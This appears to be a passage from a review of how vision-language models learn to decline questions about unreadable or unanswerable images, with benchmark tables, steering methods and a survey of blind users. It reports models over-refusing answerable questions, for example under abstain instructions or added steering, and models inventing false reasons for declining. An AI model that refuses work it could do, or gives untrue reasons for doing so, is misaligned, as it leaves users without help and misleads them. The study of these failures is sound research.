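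Suresh and colleagues found no sign that the models had begun to refuse everything. None of the trained versions refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image. Their accuracy on a sample of MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, with no statistically significant changes.

However, describing a picture is an easy request. The study has no answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones, so it doesn't show whether a model with a 95 percent refusal rate can tell the two apart.

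### Counting the correct answers that training loses

An average accuracy score can hide the harm from false abstention, because a newly trained model may also correct some old mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, therefore compared each model's answers with those it had given before it learned to abstain. The goal was to increase correct abstention while limiting the share of questions on which a correct answer was lost:

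maximize correct abstention, subject to L ≤ ε

Here L is the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly before the change but not after it, and ε is the largest value of L the developer will accept.

Zhang's method, ReFrain, does not change the trained model. A probe uses the scores the model gives to every possible first token to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, software replaces the answer with "none of the above", which is one of the options in the question. The developer chooses the threshold using separate calibration images, on which they can count how many correct answers each setting would lose.

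The table shows results for a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that had already learned to answer this kind of multiple-choice question. The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Correct abstention | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.63% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed in calibration | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
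| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 |
| Supervised refusal training | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe at its default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |

CLIP-UP EmbLoRA adds a signal about how well the image and text match, and trains the model to use it. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points, because 41 corrections offset most of the 62 correct answers it lost. The threshold has a large effect, as the last row shows: at its default setting, the same probe caught far more unanswerable questions but lost 298 correct answers.

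ReFrain can only replace an answer with a refusal, so it can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question. Supervised training sometimes gives a better balance. On a separate set of diagrams, its rate of correct abstention was 4.9 points higher than that of ReFrain with the 0.5 percent limit. On the set's 912 answerable questions, supervised training lost four correct answers and corrected five wrong ones, while ReFrain lost none.

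Zhang shows that if the threshold loses no correct answers during calibration, the chance of losing any on a new group of questions about an image is at most 1 in K + 1, where K is the number of calibration groups. With 183 groups, that is about 0.5 percent. But the bound holds only if the new images come from the same mix as the calibration images, so a threshold set on clean scans has no such guarantee for dark phone photos.

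The unanswerable questions also came from MM-UPD, which doesn't test legibility, so the results don't show how many correct answers a model would lose if it learned to decline illegible text. A developer could use the same count to find out, by listing every field the model reads correctly before training and checking which ones it declines afterwards.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to balance answering against abstaining. Zhang describes one method, SAVOR, that includes abstention in the reward, and another, TAPS, that rewards only accuracy and handles abstention with a separate probe. With TAPS, a developer can adjust how often the system abstains without retraining the model.

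### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers record activations for two groups of examples, such as questions the model refused and questions it answered. They subtract one group's average from the other's to get a direction, then add that direction to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the change.

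Suresh and colleagues built their steering direction from questions that each model had either refused or answered without an added instruction. Across three models and seven prompt conditions, steering raised refusals of unanswerable questions by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Without an added instruction, the increases were 4.4 to 8.0 points, far smaller than the increases of 60 points or more from supervised training.

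The direction itself seems to matter, because neither a random direction of the same strength nor one made after shuffling the labels "refused" and "answered" clearly increased refusals. The steered models refused none of 704 simple requests to describe images, and their accuracy on the exam questions changed by less than half a point. As with the trained models, these checks don't include answerable questions about things that are hard to see.

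Pramono and colleagues produced much larger changes on TRAPSBench, the benchmark of simulated videos. They took the difference between a model's activations for unanswerable and answerable videos, then added it to the model's activations as it processed other answerable videos. The table shows the percentage of answerable videos that each model declined before and after this change.

| Model | Standard prompt | With permission to say "I don't know" |
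|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 1 | 11 → 54 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3 → 17 | 25 → 39 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13 → 50 | 16 → 50 |

All of these abstentions are false, because the videos did show the answers. The researchers chose this test to find out whether the direction could control abstention, and it could. They also subtracted the direction on unanswerable videos. When Qwen had permission to decline, this reduced the share it declined from 67 percent to 32 percent. But they didn't test adding the direction to both kinds of video, so the results don't show that steering would make a model decline more selectively.

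Qwen barely responded to added steering unless the prompt gave it permission to decline, while LLaVA responded equally with or without that permission. Pramono and colleagues interpret Qwen's result as a sign that the standard prompt blocks a signal the model already has, but the difference between the two models means this can't be assumed of others.

Some directions also worked better than others in new situations. In Qwen, directions from scenes with a wall raised abstention on answerable videos of other scenes to 75 percent, while directions from scenes with unpredictable motion, such as tumbling dice, raised it to only 15 percent. The researchers suggest that a wall makes missing evidence obvious, but a video that ends early looks intact. A receipt with an illegible total also looks mostly intact, so a direction learned from such receipts might not work well on other kinds of missing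 evidence.

### Steering only some questions

Adding the same direction to every question risks more false abstention. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to reduce this risk by adjusting the strength for each question. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a small number of features:

h ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

Each dⱼ is the direction of one feature, aⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Most aⱼ are zero, which makes it easier to find features linked to a particular behavior.

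Three features were more active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly chose "Unanswerable", and three others were more active when it answered a question correctly. A method called Dr. No strengthens the first group and weakens the second. A gate value between 0 and 1 controls the size of the change, which is larger when the features linked to abstention are already active.

The table shows results on multiple-choice questions from UNK-VQA, including those about altered photos. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either one is low.

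| Method | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Best confidence threshold | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Ordinary steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Dr. No had the best balance, but it beat ordinary steering by only half a point and reduced correct answers by six points. The instruction made LLaVA decline almost everything, so even a modest method compares well with it.

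Hasanov and colleagues found that Dr. No's results on MM-UPD depended on what was wrong with the question. When the question didn't fit the image, Dr. No raised dual accuracy, which requires both items in a pair to be right, from 53.4 to 57.6 percent, the best result of any method. When the correct option was missing, it raised dual accuracy from 24.6 to 30.2 percent, but a simple instruction reached 37.7 percent and a token-probability threshold reached 41.3 percent.

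The researchers searched for features using examples of mismatched images, missing objects, false premises and missing options, none of which involved blur or small text. The features worked unevenly even on problems similar to those in the search, so there is little reason to expect them to detect illegible digits without new examples.

### Whether the stated reason is true

A model can learn when to decline a question without learning why. In a system tested by He and Chen, a classifier decided whether a question was answerable and an unchanged Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote the reply. If the classifier rejected a question, the software started the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and Qwen completed the sentence.

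This system chose correctly between answering and declining 81.33 percent of the time. But only 26 percent of its replies also had the right content, meaning a correct answer or a correct explanation of what was missing, compared with 30 percent for the original model without the classifier. Once it had begun a sentence declining to answer, the model had to give a reason, and it could invent one just as it invents a total.

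Training on explanations helps, but models still make the right choice more often than they give the right content. One variant, trained to write a decision token first but without Rep2Act's extra losses, made the right choice 77.33 percent of the time and gave the right content 52.67 percent of the time. Some of the content failures were wrong answers to answerable questions, so the figures don't give a separate rate for false explanations. One Qwen model wrote the reference explanations and another judged the replies against them, so both could have missed the same error.

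Suresh and colleagues labeled each refusal by the kind of reason it gave. When steering changed an answer into a refusal, the new reply cited a problem with the visual evidence in 42.6 to 81.6 percent of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The label does not show whether the reply correctly identified what was missing.

The letter labels in KIE-HVQA allow a more direct check. The researchers know which letters they damaged, so software can compare those letters with the ones the model flags. A similar test on receipts could require the model to name the field and the digits it can't read, such as "the second digit of the total is hidden", and count the refusal as correct only if those are the digits the tester obscured.

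## Handling unreadable images in a working system

Even when a model reports exactly which characters it can't read, its user still has no meter reading or medicine name. A system can often do more by checking the picture before passing it to the model, looking again at part of the original file, returning only what is legible, asking for another photo, or passing the case to a person.

The choice matters most for blind and low-vision people, who often can't check an answer against the picture. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 such people in the United States who use AI tools to describe images. About three quarters used the tools at least weekly to identify products such as food and toiletries, and 45 percent relied mostly or entirely on AI to read medication labels. More than half rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a tool's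 description of a product.

Some respondents had caught serious mistakes, including wrong names for medicines. One person's tool mistook canned pears for canned peaches. Her husband is allergic to peaches, so the opposite mistake could have been dangerous.

### How much accuracy falls on poor photos

Garg and colleagues then tested four models on 1,859 photos of single products from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people. Of these photos, 729 had nothing wrong with them, and 1,130 had a problem such as blur, poor framing or rotation that at least four of five crowd workers had flagged. The researchers kept only photos that at least three of the five workers could describe and whose product the researchers could confirm themselves. They checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand and counted a description as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. The table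 gives the percentage of correct descriptions.

| Problem with the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
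| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| All low-quality photos | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

Fifty-nine percent of the low-quality photos had more than one problem. The researchers report that blur cut the odds of a correct description by 88.3 percent, poor framing by 84.5 percent and rotation by 79.5 percent. Accuracy fell by less, because odds fall faster than percentages when accuracy starts near 100 percent. For GPT-4.1, the baseline in their statistical model, the blur figure corresponds to a drop in accuracy from about 97 to 82 percent.

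The study doesn't measure how often the models invented something. A description could count as wrong for leaving out a detail, which is much safer than inventing one. For example, Llama described a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends candy only as "Lemon Head" candy. The prompt also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, so newer models may do better on the same photos.

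### Checking the picture before the model runs

Checking the image before the model runs takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model's ability to detect its own limits. Software can confirm that an image arrived, which would prevent the invented descriptions that follow a failed upload. It can also measure brightness, which is useful because confidence signals failed on the darkest photos.

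Rejecting every low-quality photo would withhold too many correct descriptions. GPT-4.1 described 295 products wrongly in the study, 284 of them in low-quality photos. Refusing all the low-quality photos would have prevented 96 percent of the errors, but also withheld 846 correct descriptions, more than half of the total. The exact proportions won't carry over to everyday use, since the researchers left out borderline photos.

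A quality score for the whole picture can also mislead. It can pass a sharp, well-lit receipt even if the total is too small to read, or reject a blurred photo of a soup can even if the user only wants to know whether it is soup.

Model developers' documentation is a reasonable guide to what software should look for. Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate or make mistakes on images that are low-quality, rotated or under 200 pixels. The help page for its app recommends images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. OpenAI warns about small, rotated or upside-down text, and Google advises developers to use clear images that are the right way up.

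An earlier version of OpenAI's *Images and vision* required images to be "clear enough for a human to understand". In the current version, files should be clear enough for the model to analyze. This is a better standard, since people could recognize every product in the study but the models still failed on many. It is also harder to apply, because a developer can't tell by looking whether a photo meets it.

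Software can fix some problems itself. It can turn a photo upright without losing detail, and a higher resolution setting may keep small print legible. Google notes that higher resolution helps Gemini read fine text but slows requests and uses more tokens. Compression can undo these gains, so Anthropic recommends inspecting the images an application actually sends.

### Looking again at the original file

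If the file contains more detail than the model received, the system can crop the relevant part and try again without involving the user. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.4 shows how to do this with a police report. The model first gives the position of a license number on the page. Software then cuts that region out of the original file, with a small margin, and the model reads the crop.

Cropping and enlarging an image can't restore detail that the camera never captured. A crop can also show the wrong part of the page. Claude gives positions in pixels of the resized image, so the software has to convert them before cropping the original. In Anthropic's example, an A4 scan shrinks from 1,520 to 1,307 pixels in height. A field 1,200 pixels down the resized page is about 1,396 pixels down the original, so software that skipped the conversion would crop almost 200 pixels too high. The model might then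 correctly read a neighboring number instead of the intended one. Positions on a fixed grid, which OpenAI uses in its example, avoid this mistake.

A tight crop may also hide what a number means. The police report has a license number for each of two vehicles, and a crop of only the digits doesn't show whose they are. Anthropic advises against cutting away important context just to enlarge text.

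The second reading also needs a way to report that the number is unreadable. OpenAI's first prompt forbids guessing the license number, but the output must contain exactly two positions, even if the model finds only one. The next step must output a string for the number, and neither the prompt nor the format provides a value for "unreadable". The published reading is "S76389777", a letter and eight digits, although the first prompt described a seven-digit number. Either the description or the reading is wrong, and a simple format check would have caught the conflict.

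### When to answer and when to leave a gap

After the last reading, the system has to decide whether to give an answer. The rule for test scores applies here too. If a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses c and abstaining gains nothing, the system should answer only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c). But here c should reflect the harm of a wrong answer. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, c is 9 and the system should answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. For the flavor of a soup, c might be 1, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, while for the name of a medicine it might be 99, which sets the threshold at 99 percent.

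Suppose a user photographs an electricity meter and glare hides one digit, leaving "47?3". If the missing digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, a guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If a correct reading scores 1 and a wrong one loses c, then with c at 9 a guess scores 0.1 − 9 × 0.9 = −8 on average. Guessing would be worthwhile only if c were below 1/9, meaning that a wrong reading did hardly any harm.

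The system can report the reading as "47?3" instead of guessing the missing digit or returning nothing. If the three visible digits are right, the true reading is one of ten values from 4,703 to 4,793. That may be enough to show that the household's usage is normal. If last month's reading was 4,785, only 4,793 is higher. Software can then fill in the 9, as long as last month's reading was correct and the software labels the digit as inferred.

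The digits given in a partial answer can still be wrong. If each digit has a 97 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 88.5 percent, below the 90 percent threshold, while the chance that a given three are right is 91.3 percent. A mark over one digit can also make the others look more certain than they are.

A system must show the user where a character could not be read. If software deletes the question mark, "47?3" becomes 473, which looks like a complete reading. Some screen readers skip punctuation, so a spoken reply should put the gap into words, such as "four, seven, one digit I can't read, three". In a database, it is safer to store the text with a status for each character, such as read, inferred or unreadable, and leave the final number field empty.

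The image guides from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't advise telling a model that it may decline to answer. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* does recommend giving Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know", but its example involves a written report rather than an image. Such permission also makes models decline more often on images, although some then decline too often. A model told to mark illegible text may still invent words, as happened with the Uruguayan archive.

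The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of p, so a developer should set it using photos from the system's own users. These photos should have known answers and include enough dark and blurred examples to show where the estimate fails.

### Asking for another photo

When glare hides a digit or half a label is outside the frame, the obvious next step is to take a new photo, which can capture details that no processing could recover from the old one. But this takes the user more time and effort. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, nearly half of the people said it usually took them two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product, and 63 percent said they usually needed two or three photos. Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part.

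Existing tools already give users advice on taking photos. Microsoft's Seeing AI, for example, beeps to help them move an object or barcode into view. Fourteen respondents commented favorably on the beeps, while 27 had negative or mixed experiences. One complaint was that the tool pushes users to fit a whole object into the frame when they care about only a small part of it.

Be My AI comments on a photo after the user has taken it, and may suggest another picture or a call to a volunteer. Of the 47 people who commented on this feature, 26 were positive. Others found that it identified a bad photo without explaining what to change. One respondent said "you have to tell someone how to fix it" and pointed out that people who have been blind since birth may have no idea how photos work. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough.

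The tools also help least with some important problems, such as distance. On a scale from 1 to 4, respondents rated the effect of distance on descriptions at 3.45, almost as high as blur at 3.50, but they rated the tools' help in judging distance at only 2.22, compared with 2.74 for blur.

Models can offer advice without a special feature for it. Huh and colleagues found that GPT-4V made suggestions, such as how to take a better picture, in 63 percent of its replies to unanswerable questions from blind users. Human describers made suggestions in 27 percent of their replies, and the other five models in 3 to 15 percent. GPT-4V also made suggestions in 35 percent of its replies to answerable questions, when another photo was often unnecessary. These figures don't measure whether the suggestions led to better photos.

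A request for a new photo should include the problem and how to fix it. "I can read 47 and 3, but glare covers the third digit. Tilt the phone a little and try again" is more useful than "Please take a clearer photo." The reason also has to be true, and models do give false reasons for declining. If a model reports glare when the meter is too far away, the user will take another useless picture.

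The system should keep what it has read from earlier photos. If a second photo of a meter shows the third digit but hides the last one, software can combine the two readings, provided both photos show the same meter and the digits visible in both agree. After one or two failed attempts, it makes more sense to offer a different kind of help than to ask for another photo.

### Passing the case to a person

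A person can use knowledge that the model lacks and ask what the user needs. In the study by Huh and colleagues, expert describers gave answers to 99 of the 230 questions that most crowd workers had marked unanswerable. Some of those answers were tentative, but a system that treated all 230 questions as unanswerable would have withheld all 99. But the describers couldn't answer some questions that the crowd workers could, because they didn't recognize the object.

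Sending a person the same bad photo may not help much. A live video call is better because the person can tell the user where to point the camera. Some of the survey respondents had learned to take better photos from interpreters at Aira, a service that connects blind people with trained staff. The interpreters told them how to angle the camera and adjust their surroundings.

Handing a photo over to a human helper can also expose something the user wanted to keep private. In the survey, 54 percent leaned towards human help when safety mattered most, but 56 percent preferred to use only AI when personal privacy mattered most. Some found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with a stranger. However, more respondents favored people than AI for the security of their data. The system should therefore ask before it shares a photo and explain who will see it.

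In an organization that processes documents, the person who reviews unreadable images is usually an employee with a queue. The system should send them the original crop and the reason for the hand-over, and hide the model's guess until they have tried to read the field themselves. A very cautious model may hand over so many cases that reviewers have less time for each one and start approving its guesses, which weakens the check.

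### The cost of declining too often

The rule for answering treats abstention as free, but another photo takes minutes and a call may cost privacy. If abstaining costs the user a, answering is better when its average gain, p − c(1 − p), is greater than −a, which lowers the threshold:

p > (c − a) / (1 + c)

With c at 9 and a at 1, the threshold falls from 90 to 80 percent. So a system can reasonably answer more readily when the user has already failed twice to get a better photo, unless a mistake would cause severe harm.

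This drawback deserves attention because the error survey respondents reported most often was an accurate description that left out critical information, such as the color of a lipstick or the kind of beans in a can. They reported completely made-up descriptions least often, but these may be underreported because users can't see the picture and may not notice the error. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind participants caught only half of an object recognizer's mistakes, even after repeated attempts.

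Constant warnings also cause problems. Blind evaluators told Huh and colleagues that GPT-4V's frequent remarks about image quality were repetitive and unnecessary, unless they explained why it couldn't answer. The evaluators trusted Gemini's short answers partly because these expressed less uncertainty than answers from GPT-4V and the human describers. But sighted evaluators, who saw the pictures, rated Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness. Users may therefore trust a system that admits doubt less than one that is more often wrong, particularly if it expresses doubt about details they didn't ask for.

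Many users would rather have a hedged guess than nothing. "Probably tomato soup, but I can't read the flavor" is useful to someone who remembers buying two cans of tomato and one of chicken. A clearly marked wrong guess also does less harm, because the user can check it before acting. This makes c smaller and lowers the threshold. With medicines, the user may have no safe way to check, so the system should give only the letters it can read and offer to connect the user with a pharmacist or another sighted person.
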